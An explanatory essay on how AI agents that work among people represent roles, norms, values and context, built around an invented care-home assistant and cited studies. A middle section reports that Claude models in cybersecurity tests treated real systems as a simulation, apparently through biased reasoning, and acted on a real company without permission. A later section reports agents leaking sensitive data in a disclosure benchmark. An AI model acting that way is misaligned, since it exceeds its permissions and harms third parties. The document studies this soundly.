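# How artificial agents that work with people represent and use roles, norms and values

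## What roles, norms and values are, and why an agent among people needs them

Artificial agents are software systems or robots that perceive their surroundings and choose actions to reach goals. Those that work among people, such as care robots, office assistants, tutors or drivers, have to judge what is appropriate as well as what completes the task. Researchers in computer science, psychology and philosophy analyse that judgement in terms of the roles people occupy, the norms that hold in a place, and the values at stake.

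An invented case shows why an agent needs more than its task. A care home runs a software assistant instructed to support the residents. A resident tells it that she skipped her evening pill and asks it not to tell anyone. Soon after, the night nurse comes on shift and asks for a report. Then the resident's daughter phones to ask how her mother is.

"Support the resident" fits every option the assistant has. Keeping quiet supports her as an adult who runs her own life. Telling the nurse may support her health, depending on the pill. Talking to the daughter could comfort the family or betray the resident. Dignum (2022), in *Social Practices*, treats this as normal for companion robots and similar systems, which people expect to support a user but which have no fixed protocol or objective for doing so, and therefore have to work from close observation of the situation.

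Some of what the assistant lacks is written down. NICE, the body that issues guidance on health and social care in England, recommends that when a resident refuses a medicine, care home staff record the circumstances, and her reasons if she will give them, unless they already have an agreed plan for such a refusal. Staff should also tell the prescriber about an ongoing refusal if the resident agrees. Prescribers must start by assuming that residents can make their own decisions. But NICE addresses the recommendation on refusals to registered nurses and social care practitioners, so somebody has to decide whether an assistant that hears about a refusal has the same duty.

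### Roles

A role is a social position, such as nurse, assistant or daughter, that carries expectations, duties, permissions and powers towards other positions. Whoever holds the position has its duties. When the night nurse goes home in the morning, for example, the day nurse becomes responsible for the medicines record. *Interactions as Social Practices* (2018) presents a formal model of interaction in which any actor who takes on a role should follow that role's norms.

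Roles usually come in pairs, and the pairs are often unequal. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a boss, who may give an employee orders but may not be given orders in return. The paper also describes a chatbot whose user writes of feeling lonely and depressed, with nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss the user's personal life and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This is a reasonable limit for a maths tutor or a sales agent, but the same reply from a mental health screener in a wellness app looks like a programming error. Anyone judging the reply therefore has to know the chatbot's role.

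What people accept from someone in a role can also depend on whether a human or a robot fills it. *Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) reviews six earlier studies by Laakasuo and colleagues on patients who refuse medication. People in those studies found it less acceptable for a robot than for a human to medicate a patient by force, but they made no such distinction when the carer respected the refusal. A care-home assistant that copies a good nurse may therefore still act in ways that people find less acceptable from a robot.

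### Norms, and what they are not

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that each other follow it. This demand is mainly what distinguishes a norm from a widespread preference. Taking milk in coffee is a preference, because people who do it don't insist that others do the same. Queueing for the coffee is a norm, because customers expect it of one another and object when somebody pushes in. Both behaviors are common, so an observer who only counted how many people did each could not tell which was the norm.

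Shared habits also differ from norms, because people would keep them whatever they expected others to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses the example of brushing teeth in the morning.

Conventions are more closely related to norms. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, give the example of walking on the right of the pavement. Neither side is better in itself. Each walker keeps right because the others do, and a walker who keeps left bumps into people, so nobody has to enforce the convention. By contrast, two friends who stop to chat in the middle of the pavement come to no harm, since everyone walks round them, but a passer-by may well tell them to move aside. This is a sanction, a response that penalises a norm violation, and it shows that the rule against blocking the pavement is a social norm. A law adds an authority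 that writes the rule down and sets penalties for breaking it.

| | Everyday example | In a care home (invented, except the law) | What follows a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Milk in coffee | A resident likes tea with her pill | Nothing |
| Habit | Brushing teeth in the morning | A nurse starts her round at the far end of the corridor | She has to think about her route |
| Convention | Walking on the right | Trolleys keep to the left | Collisions |
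| Social norm | Queueing | Staff knock before they enter a room | Frowns, complaints, exclusion |
| Law | A speed limit | Rules on storing controlled drugs | A penalty from an authority |

The rows overlap. Someone who keeps right on an empty street at midnight is following a norm, since there is nobody to coordinate with. Mellema and colleagues recount that when the Netherlands raised the limit on some highways from 120 to 130 kilometres an hour, many drivers kept to 120 for a while, following the old limit as a norm after it had stopped being the law. Other norms are never written down, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. An assistant that had memorised the law and the home's written policies would still not know how to behave there.

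Researchers disagree on whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) define a normative action as one backed by a community's conventional patterns of sanctioning, where a sanction can be anything from imprisonment to a frown. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out, arguing that a community could hold a norm that nobody has ever needed to enforce. A machine that identifies norms only by seeing people scolded will miss the norms that everybody follows, which may be the majority in a well-run care home. The definition without sanctions therefore seems a better guide for an agent that has to fit in, though the agent can still treat sanctions as evidence of a norm.

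### Values

A value is a broad standard, such as autonomy or health, by which people judge actions, outcomes and norms across many contexts. Its breadth separates it from a norm. The norm about refused medicines requires particular people to make a particular record. Health, as a value, applies to the pill, the menu, the fire doors and the staff rota, but doesn't specify what to record.

A broad value can support opposite actions. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) argue in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that values often work indirectly, by shaping routines and norms, and are usually too abstract to link directly to behaviour. In their example, two people appeal to the good of the community, one to defend a polluting factory for its jobs and the other to oppose it for its pollution. The resident's wellbeing can likewise justify either keeping her secret or revealing it.

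Values can also conflict with each other. Soares and colleagues gave 524 adults, most of them Brazilian or Portuguese, one of eight versions of a story in which a human or robotic carer faces a patient who refuses medication. The carer either accepted the refusal or put the patient's health first and did not accept it. Participants found it more morally acceptable to respect the refusal, and they rated the carer who did so as warmer but less competent and less trustworthy. The volunteers were recruited through social networks and acquaintances and judged a written story in which nobody asks for secrecy, so the result does not apply directly to the skipped pill. It still suggests that people will judge the assistant less favourably in some respect whichever answer it gives.

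### How the three connect

The NICE recommendation on refusals shows how roles, norms and values connect. The role, "care home staff", determines who the norm applies to, and the context, a resident refusing a medicine, determines when it applies. The exception for an existing plan is a defeater, an "unless" clause that suspends or replaces a rule in stated circumstances. The rule is based on values, including the resident's safety and her right to take part in decisions about her care. These values give staff a reason to follow the norm, and give critics grounds to object if record-keeping becomes a way of pressing residents to take medicines.

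Context here means the features of a situation that determine which norms apply: place, time, activity, and who is present in what role. For example, talking loudly is fine outdoors but rude in a cinema. Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they collected applied to only one scene. They describe this as initial research, and the figure must depend on how specifically one words a norm ("be quiet" covers more scenes than "whisper at the issue desk"). But even if the figure were much lower, no single list of good manners would suit every occasion.

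An agent with sound values could perhaps work out some norms for itself. But Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, stress that many norms are arbitrary, such as dress codes, greeting rituals and other rules that don't affect anyone's material welfare but that groups still enforce vigorously. Such rules also differ between groups and can change within a single episode of interaction. An agent therefore has to find out whether the staff of a particular care home call residents by their first names, because it cannot deduce this from a value such as dignity.

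Leibo and colleagues describe three questions that a person implicitly answers before acting: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does someone like me do in a situation like this? The first is about context, the second about role, and the third about norms. No separate question covers values, which is an important omission.

### What a community demands and what ought to be done

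What people in a given position do is a descriptive question that can be answered by watching and asking them, but what they ought to do is an ethical question, and the two answers can differ. Mellema and colleagues recall that the norm in the Netherlands used to be that women stayed at home with the children and did not take paid jobs. In time people came to regard this as morally right as well as usual. Feminists then attacked the norm by appealing to women's rights and opportunities, while some religious groups defended it by appealing to their own values. An accurate description of the norm would not have settled that dispute. Harmful norms can also last, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on social norms notes, inefficiency alone is not enough to end a norm.

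Even the descriptive question is hard to answer, because people misjudge each other's views. The same entry cites a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. An agent that asked them about the local norm would have learned a stricter rule than any of them wanted.

Suppose that the care home's staff, out of kindness, tell relatives whatever they ask. An assistant that learns from the staff will learn to tell the daughter about the pill. But NICE says a medication review should include relatives' views only as appropriate and in line with the resident's wishes, which is at least some reason to think the staff's custom is bad. If the assistant stores "people here do this" and "this is right" as one fact, it cannot recognize that the custom might be wrong. Earp and colleagues make this distinction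 in their own field by asking separately whether people will apply the norms of human relationships to machines and whether they should.

One worry is whose ethics the assistant would apply. According to Mellema and colleagues, moral norms depend on a person's own values, and even members of the same society share only some of these. A machine that overruled nurses based on its own values would also be alarming. Recording different kinds of norms separately does not remove this difficulty, but it does allow a modest third option, in which the assistant detects a conflict between local custom and the resident's rights and refers it to someone with the authority to resolve it.

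### Why shared expectations help

Norms make an agent's work feasible, as well as giving it one more thing to get right. Cranefield and Dignum (2019), in *Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems*, consider a care robot that wakes a disabled man, brings him coffee, sees that he takes his morning pills and reads him the newspaper. A fixed script fails as soon as the man does something its writer did not foresee. Planning each exchange from first principles is no better, because the robot must then allow for every possible reaction. They propose using social practices, which are shared routines that let each party know roughly what to expect without fixing every step.

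A shared routine can reduce the number of courses a conversation is likely to take, so an agent has fewer to prepare for. Suppose a conversation has six turns, with four possible reactions at each, giving 4⁶ = 4,096 possible courses. If all reactions are equally likely, a plan for 19 of those courses covers about 0.5% of conversations. Now suppose a shared routine makes one reaction 90% likely at every turn, independently of the other turns. The expected course and the 18 courses with exactly one unexpected reaction then account for about 89% of conversations. The agent can prepare for those 19 and improvise in the rest.

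Experimental support comes from *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 96 people played a computer game where one player steers a pedestrian and the other a vehicle towards the same crossing. Players earn points for passing first, lose points for changing speed, and are both heavily penalised for a collision. Across 3,456 rounds, the researchers tracked how uncertain the outcome was from moment to moment using entropy, which is near zero when one outcome is almost sure and high when several remain possible. Entropy dropped early in the best rounds but stayed high until late in rounds that ended in a collision.

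That contrast is partly built in, since two players who both refuse to yield will keep the outcome open until they crash. The researchers got better evidence by applying the lesson. They wrote three principles into the instructions of language models: keep the outcome predictable, let one party claim priority while the other yields, and respect whoever has the advantage. A program trained on the result then played against people in real time and scored nearly four times as much as the baseline strategy, and 43% more than pairs of humans. The gain can't be credited to any one principle, and a game with two keys is very different from care at a bedside. But caution alone was not enough. Models told to put collision avoidance first did avoid collisions, but they hung back far more than people do.

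People also predict what the agent will do. If evening reports in the care home normally mention missed medicines, the night nurse will take a report that mentions none to mean that the resident had her pill. If the resident missed it, the assistant could leave the nurse with a false belief without saying anything false, only because they share this routine.

To get from the resident's confession to an answer for the nurse, the assistant has to recognise the situation, identify who is present and in what role, find the norms that bind those roles there, and weigh them against the values at stake. It must anticipate what the others expect, resolve any conflict and act, then use their reactions to correct its understanding of how things are done in the home.

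## Recognising which situation the agent is in

The first component of an agent that follows norms infers the context from perceived features. The care-home assistant might perceive that it is in the lounge at half past nine in the evening, with a resident in an armchair and a woman in uniform coming through the door with a chart. It might judge this to be a "private talk with a resident" or a "staff handover", and it should behave quite differently in the two.

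Malle and colleagues point out that a context includes the agent's own role as well as the place, the time, the activity and the roles of the other people present. A camera and a clock supply some of this almost directly, but the rest consists of relations. For example, a woman holding a chart is taking part in a handover only if she is the incoming nurse and somebody else is finishing a shift. In 2019 Malle and colleagues thought machines could not recognise such relations. Models that take in images as well as text now describe everyday scenes well, so that view is out of date, but it is still true that the number of relations an agent could check grows much faster than the number of people and objects in view. Twenty people and objects in a lounge form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and some of the relations between them take minutes or hours to show, as when a visitor has stayed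 too long.

### Two ways from features to norms

Malle and colleagues describe two ways in which an agent could get from features to norms. In one, the agent collects enough features to make a particular context likely, and that context activates all the norms associated with it. In the other, single features activate norms directly, without the agent deciding what context it is in. A person giving a speech activates "be quiet", an empty chair activates "sit down", and a phone on the next seat activates "leave it alone". Because these features tend to occur together at lectures, the agent ends up with roughly the norms of a lecture without having the concept of one.

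DYALab's *Context-Sensitive Planning* describes a robot architecture that classifies situations by place. It connects a place-recognition module to a task planner that takes norms into account, so the robot can detect when its own plan violates a norm and refuse to carry it out. Place is a good guide to the situation in a building where each room has one use, but it would not help the care-home assistant much, since the private talk and the handover happen in the same lounge.

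An agent that classifies its situation first has the most work to do at the start. It has to gather and combine features, including relational ones that are awkward to handle, before it has any norms to act on. Little work remains after that, because the label retrieves a short list of norms. Malle and colleagues warn that comparing every course of action with every known norm could quickly lead to a computational explosion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent plans five steps ahead with ten options at each step and knows 1,000 norms. It has 100,000 possible plans and would need 100 million comparisons. If it knows that only the 20 norms of a handover apply, it needs two million. The drawback is that one wrong label retrieves a whole set of wrong norms.

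Direct activation takes little computation for each feature, starts at once, and works in situations that nobody has a name for. But it activates more norms than apply, and the agent has to sort out those that clash. It can also activate the wrong norm when a feature appears without the others that usually accompany it. The chart would activate "report on the residents" even if the nurse had finished her shift and come in with her coat on to say goodnight. Some norms also depend on a combination of features, so no single object in the lounge could activate "don't discuss a resident's medicines while another resident can hear".

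Nobody knows which of the two is closer to what people do. Malle and colleagues suggest some ways to save effort that draw on both. An agent that works only in a nursing home meets a limited number of contexts, so its designers can give it a list of tell-tale signs, which is faster and more accurate than scanning everything. The agent can also use norms and contexts to narrow each other down. A few salient features activate a few norms, and since most norms in their data belonged to a single scene, even a few are a strong clue to the context. The agent can then test its guess by looking for further features and watching whether other people behave as they would in that context. In the lounge, the assistant guesses from the chart that a handover is taking place, so it checks the time and looks for a second nurse.

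This mixture looks like the most practical choice for an agent that stays in one building. Some researchers object that no set of features can capture a context, which would be a problem for all of these methods.

### Updating the judgement

Malle and colleagues think it more plausible that an agent combines features into an overall estimate of how likely a context is, rather than requiring every feature to be present. The agent can then still recognise a handover when the chart is missing. Bayes' rule is one way to combine the features. The agent starts with a prior probability for each context and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how often the observed feature occurs in that context. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

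Here is the rule at work in the lounge, with illustrative numbers. At half past nine the assistant gives a probability of 0.7 to a private talk and 0.3 to a staff handover. Then the nurse appears with her chart. Suppose this happens in one private talk in ten (likelihood 0.1) and in eight handovers in ten (likelihood 0.8). The probability of a handover becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

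Private talks and staff handovers have different norms. In a private talk, the assistant should let the resident decide what anyone else hears. In a handover, staff expect to learn what the next shift needs to know, which may well include a skipped pill.

Later evidence can also reverse the judgement. Suppose the nurse puts the chart down, sits beside the resident and takes her hand, which happens in 60% of private talks and 10% of handovers. The probability of a handover falls to about 0.36. An assistant that had stopped checking after settling on "handover" would have started its report at the wrong moment.

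This calculation makes two assumptions that often fail. First, multiplying in this way treats the features as independent within each context. If the assistant counted the nurse's uniform as separate evidence, with the same likelihoods as the chart, it would reach 0.96 instead of 0.77. But nurses who carry charts nearly always wear uniforms, so it would have learned almost nothing from the uniform. Second, the calculation divides all the probability among the contexts on the agent's list. If the woman is an inspector and inspections aren't on the list, the assistant will become confident of something false.

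Even if the assumptions are sound, a probability of 0.77 means there is almost a one in four chance that this is not a handover. The assistant can't take back a disclosure, so it could first ask the nurse whether she has come for the report.

### A first judgement that did not give way

A search that starts from a guess tends to find support for the guess. In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models went wrong in a similar way during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), attributed the models' conduct largely to a mistaken belief that everything they met was part of the exercise.

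In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which concluded that the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. The researchers showed each output that Claude Mythos 5 had received from its surroundings, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence as real at only about 1% of its steps. It described what it saw as part of the simulation at 72% of steps and ignored the question at the rest. An internal research model, which spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, did better but still decided that it was inside a complete replica. It read 31% of the evidence from that period as real, compared with 66% for a copy that saw each item separately.

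The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but its earlier conclusion changed how it interpreted it. An agent with good reason to expect a simulation should discount signs of reality to some extent, because a good simulation is supposed to look real. Suppose the instructions justified 99% confidence in a simulation, and each new, independent observation was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After seven such observations, the real internet would be more probable. Mythos 5 worked through well over a thousand steps. But an agent cannot find out that it is wrong if it treats evidence against its conclusion as support for it, as Mythos 5 sometimes did when it took realistic details as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

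This may not have been an honest mistake. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might be, but its behaviour changed little until a message stated this outright. The model's internal activity weakly suggested doubts it had not expressed. Anthropic's description, "biased reasoning", could mean that the model's wish to finish the task partly shaped how it interpreted the context.

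Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It correctly recognised that the company was real, but wrongly assumed that the exercise gave it permission to act on that company, because the company was reachable and had the same name as a fictional one in the instructions.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had the lowest rates of biased reasoning among Anthropic's production models on a later test. The general problem can also arise outside cybersecurity. If an installer set up the care-home assistant with the line "this is a demonstration and the residents are actors" and forgot to delete it, the assistant would need to treat what real residents say and do as evidence against that line.

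### Noticing that a norm applies

An agent can also see a scene correctly and still not notice that it contains a reason to act differently. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 550 computer-generated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. A model sees the scene from the agent's viewpoint, receives an ordinary goal and a fixed list of actions, and plans what to do. In one task, the goal is to go to a rubbish bin across the road. A pedestrian crossing is in view, but the instruction doesn't mention it. The agent can reach the bin with or without using the crossing, so the researchers could score reaching the goal and following the norm separately. They scored only the model's actions, not what it wrote about politeness.

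GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene at three levels of help. With no cue, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In nearly half of these trials (779 of 1,650), the model reached the goal but broke the norm. A cue that named a broad category, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised compliance to 43.9%, and a cue that stated the specific rule raised it to 63.8%.

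The averages cover tasks with very different results. Without a cue, the models kept out of someone else's bedroom in 0.7% of trials when they were looking for a friend's ball, compared with 71.3% when they were given the rule. They never put the mop back after cleaning the floor, but they left a friend's drinks alone, as the norm required, in 56% of trials. The mop result may be weak evidence of how well the models read a scene, because putting the mop back comes after the stated goal, and an episode ends when the model decides that the task is complete.

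Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of cue to find out what kind of help mattered. The first was a written description of the relevant things in the scene, without the norm. The second was five general norms retrieved from NormBank, a collection of about 150,000 entries. The third was a hint from a small model trained to describe the evidence in a picture and suggest a norm.

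| What Gemini 3 Pro received besides the scene and the goal | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Broad category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five retrieved general norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint from the small model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

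The description mostly put into words what was visible in the picture the model already had. Yet it brought compliance to 67.1%, almost as high as stating the rule did, while the retrieved norms left it at 24.5%. Gemini had evidently learned most of the norms and could act on them. Without help, it usually failed to pick out the visible facts that made a norm relevant, which is the step from features to context.

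But that can't be the whole explanation, because giving Gemini the broad category doubled its compliance even though it added no information about the scene. Part of the failure was that Gemini had not checked whether any norm applied. Designers can address this part easily with a standing instruction to check for norms before acting.

Other studies also find that models do much better when someone brings up the relevant norm. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) asked models whether characters kept or broke five norms. GPT-4o, an older model than any in NormAct, answered correctly 98.75% of the time from text and 92.5% from images. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) reports that language models struggled to apply norms consistently in everyday physical situations unless the researchers stated the norms.

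An agent that recognises the norm can still fail to reconcile it with its goal. Zhao and colleagues had a program sort the failures by cause. Failures to infer the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials with no cue to 12.5% with the specific rule, while failures to reconcile the norm with the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These labels are rough, since a human reviewer agreed with 97 of 120. But Gemini showed a similar trade-off with the scene descriptions, reaching its goal less often with them than without.

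The comparison between descriptions and retrieved norms is weaker evidence than the figures suggest. People wrote the descriptions, and some nearly state the norm. The one for the bedroom task includes the sentence "You need to consider whether you should enter". Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms suited the scene, so the problem may lie in the search rather than in the idea of supplying norms. The comparison used a single model, which tried each scene once. The scenes are synthetic, the episodes are short, with at most three rounds of planning, and the norms are not universal. The hint from the small model is better evidence in one respect, because no human pointed out what mattered. It named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes and raised compliance to 50.2%. When the researchers withheld the picture from the small model, compliance fell to 36.7%, so the gain depended on the picture.

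### Seeing and judging

An earlier test suggested that models have more trouble reasoning about norms than perceiving the scene. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of everyday activities. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Based on the models' written reasoning on 100 questions, the researchers attributed over 70% of the errors to normative reasoning and under 25% to perception.

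Some of their examples fall between the two. Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook one scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to support the lift. o3-mini mistook housework for entertainment and overlooked that the women in the scene needed help. A model can identify the people and objects in a scene and know many norms, but still misunderstand what is happening.

Retrieval worked better here than in NormAct. When Rezaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five most relevant cases from their collection, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, while randomly chosen cases raised it only to 41.3%. Their method had the model describe the context first, then used that description to find worked examples, whereas Zhao and colleagues retrieved general rules. The tests differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that stored norms help an agent that already has a fair idea of its situation, but do little to help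 it work out what that situation is.

The gap between models and people in EgoNormia may be partly an artefact of the benchmark. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers frequently disagreed with EgoNormia's answers, often because the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. Instead of using multiple choice, *NoRA* had 12 models propose actions and give the visible facts and reasons behind them. Most models matched the reference facts better than the reference actions. In one badminton scene, the person wearing the camera holds the shuttlecock out to a nearby player. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, predicted a serve across the net, which is a normal action in badminton but didn't fit what was happening in the scene.

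Scores on NoRA are low for both models and people. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.368 for matching the reference actions and 0.423 for matching the reference facts. Three people who each proposed one action per clip for 30 of the clips averaged 0.257 on the reference actions. The conditions differed, so Li and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison between people and models. It does show that a reasonable action can score low because it is not among the reference actions, so the results are better for comparing models than for judging whether any of them is competent.

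### The agent's own place in the scene

The agent's own role is part of the context, and models often get it wrong. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 questions about photographs in which people have different roles. One question uses a photograph of a baseball game from behind home plate, where the umpire stands. The right answer is to lean forward behind the plate as the umpire, but the model Qwen3.5 chose to hold the bat ready, as the visible batter was doing.

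GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, answered 66.1% of the questions correctly, while one person who tried 200 of them got 94.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% when the right response was to watch or listen, but 50.9% when it was to act. Models did better when told not to choose what another person was already doing, but they still scored far below the human. Training on similar questions raised Qwen3.5's score from 29.0% to 75.2%. On the harder questions, the trained model copied other people much less, but more often chose actions that were impossible from where it stood.

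The same weakness makes other test results look fragile. On 543 questions from EgoNormia, Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model than any in the original study, chose the right action 66.9% of the time. Jung and colleagues then replaced the option "none of the above" with something happening elsewhere in the same scene, and the model's accuracy fell to 32.4%. When they instead used an action from an unrelated video, accuracy fell only to 62.6%.

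Suppose the care-home assistant watches the night nurse hand out pills. It could recognise the medicine round and activate the right norms for it, but still wrongly conclude that it should hand out pills too.

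## Representing roles and what each role is owed

An assistant that hands out pills because the nurse does has recognised the activity but confused the nurse's job with its own. To avoid this, it needs a description of each role that doesn't depend on who fills it.

### A role as a record

Software can store a role as a record with a few fields. Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, uses three: qualifications, the conditions someone must meet to take on the role; privileges, the freedoms that come with it; and liabilities, the obligations and penalties it carries. Singh developed the scheme for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year project whose members share instruments such as buoys and underwater vehicles. For example, a teacher who joins a summer camp in the project as an educator may read all the camp's datasets and admit pupils, but must deal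 with pupils' requests for help.

Privileges include permissions and powers. A power is the ability to change what other people must or may do, usually through an official act. Singh's example is a system administrator who can admit people to a project by creating accounts, but may not do so without approval from the membership department. If she creates an account anyway, the newcomer is a member until someone revokes the account, and she may face a sanction. A capability, by contrast, is what someone is physically or technically able to do. In the cybersecurity tests, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook its capability to reach a company's systems for permission to do so.

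Two records for the care home might look like this (all entries are invented):

| Field | Night nurse | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Registered nurse | Software approved by the manager |
| Capabilities | Examine residents, give medicines | Talk, send messages, write in the medicines record |
| Duties | Record refused doses | Report missed doses to the nurse on duty |
| Permissions | Read and write in the medicines record | Read tonight's list of doses |
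| Powers | Give the assistant tasks | None |

The assistant's login lets it write in the medicines record, but it isn't permitted to. A separate list shows who holds each role at any given time. When the day nurse takes over, only that list changes, and the assistant knows whom to report to without learning anything new about nursing.

One person can hold several roles, although an organisation may rule out some combinations to keep duties separate. Singh also notes that leaving a role ends some of its norms but not necessarily all. The night nurse stops being responsible for the medicine round when she goes home, but she should still keep what she learned about the residents confidential. A program that deleted all her duties at the end of the shift would wrongly remove this one.

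### Duties to someone in particular

Each of Singh's norms is directed from one party to another, so it shows to whom the assistant owes a duty, which a list of duties doesn't. The subject is the party whose conduct the norm concerns, and the object is the party with a claim on that conduct. Each norm also specifies the organisation within which it holds, the condition that brings it into force, and the action or result it concerns. Singh uses this form for commitments, authorisations, prohibitions, sanctions and powers.

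Here are two such norms for the care home, again invented:

| Slot | A commitment | A prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The assistant | The assistant |
| Object | The nurse on duty | The resident |
| Organisation | The care home | The care home |
| Condition | The nurse asks for a report, and a resident has missed a dose | The resident has not agreed that the relative may know |
| Action | Telling the nurse about the missed dose | Telling the relative about the resident's medicines |

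A program can check both norms. When a norm's condition holds, the assistant breaks a commitment by never performing the action and a prohibition by performing it. Telling the nurse that nothing happened this evening would break the commitment, and telling the daughter about the pill would break the prohibition.

The object slot matters most for the resident's request, because in Singh's scheme the object of a norm can release the subject from it. The resident can let the assistant tell her daughter, but she can't release the assistant from its commitment to report, because the nurse is the object of that commitment.

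This seems to settle the matter against her, but only because somebody listed the nurse as the one owed the report. One could argue that the assistant owes it to the resident instead, since the report is meant to protect her health. She could then waive it, at least for a pill that is safe to miss. Either view can be written in the notation, so whoever writes the norms has to choose one.

If the assistant promises the resident that it will tell nobody, it takes on a third norm, which forbids what the first requires. Singh recommends checking that no norm in a set prohibits anyone from keeping a commitment. An assistant that ran this check before answering her would find that it could not safely make the promise. The check does not settle which norm should take priority if the assistant has already promised.

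Software can enforce only some of these norms. The care home's system can stop the daughter from opening the medicines record, but it can't stop a nurse from gossiping in the car park. Singh therefore has the system block unauthorised actions inside the organisation, and uses sanctions to back prohibitions on what people do outside it. Even a clear violation may be excusable. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher breaks an agreement by telling the press about a severe algae bloom, and the project excuses the disclosure because it protected public health.

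Singh tested the scheme with a prototype and scenarios from the ocean project, where members negotiate explicit terms. Care home staff would find it harder to fill in the slots, because they have never discussed many of their expectations.

### Who may learn what

Both of the assistant's problems are about passing on information. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than as secrecy. A flow has contextual integrity if it follows the legitimate norms of its social setting, such as healthcare or education. A full description of a flow has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms of transmission. These terms could be that the subject consents, that the recipient keeps the information in confidence,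 or that the law requires the disclosure.

| Slot | Report to the nurse | Answer to the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | The nurse responsible for the resident's care | A relative |
| Subject | The resident | The resident |
| Type of information | A missed dose | A missed dose |
| Terms of transmission | For use in her care | Only if the resident consents |

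The recipient's role and the terms distinguish the two columns, since the missed dose is the same in both. Asking whether the missed dose is "private" therefore doesn't help the assistant. Nissenbaum cites two large studies in which people judged short descriptions of information practices. They considered all five slots, and a description that left one out could be interpreted in different ways.

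The resident is in effect trying to set the terms to "in confidence". Nissenbaum doesn't think the subject's control should be the only test of privacy, so the resident's request doesn't by itself decide what the nurse may be told. If people in the home normally expect carers to share information about medicines, the theory tends to support telling the nurse. But Nissenbaum also points out that patients may lie to their doctors or stay away if they fear that information will reach the wrong people. If the resident finds out that the assistant has passed on her secret, she may not mention the next pill she skips, and then nobody can check whether skipping it matters.

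Roles that people hold elsewhere can confuse an agent. Suppose the daughter is a nurse at a hospital across town. An assistant that had stored "nurses may know about medicines" would give her the information. Singh's organisation slot prevents this, because she isn't a nurse in this care home. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) includes conversations in which the person asking would be entitled to the information in a different setting but not in the current one.

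*What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2025) applies contextual integrity to collaboration in general. It describes a factory worker who had spent months demonstrating his task to an AI system's cameras. When the developers asked him to show the camera a bearing, he hesitated and asked whether they didn't already know what one looked like. Without telling him, they had begun training a new model to recognise objects, which in effect changed his role from demonstrating a skill to supplying pictures. Users reported less confusion once the interface explained such changes. The care-home assistant's role changes in a similar way when it turns from a companion into a source for the nurse's report, and the resident ought to know this before she confides in it.

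### Tests of what agents disclose

Agents that are good at office work often pass on information that the recipient should not have. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, each combining a language model with a framework (the software through which the model uses tools), on 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and a calendar. The researchers specified in advance which facts must not reach which people, and checked that each task could be done without disclosing them. In one task, a user in human resources asks for an update on a job candidate. The agent, running GPT-6 Astra, finds a sensitive background check and sends details from it to the hiring manager, who doesn't need them.

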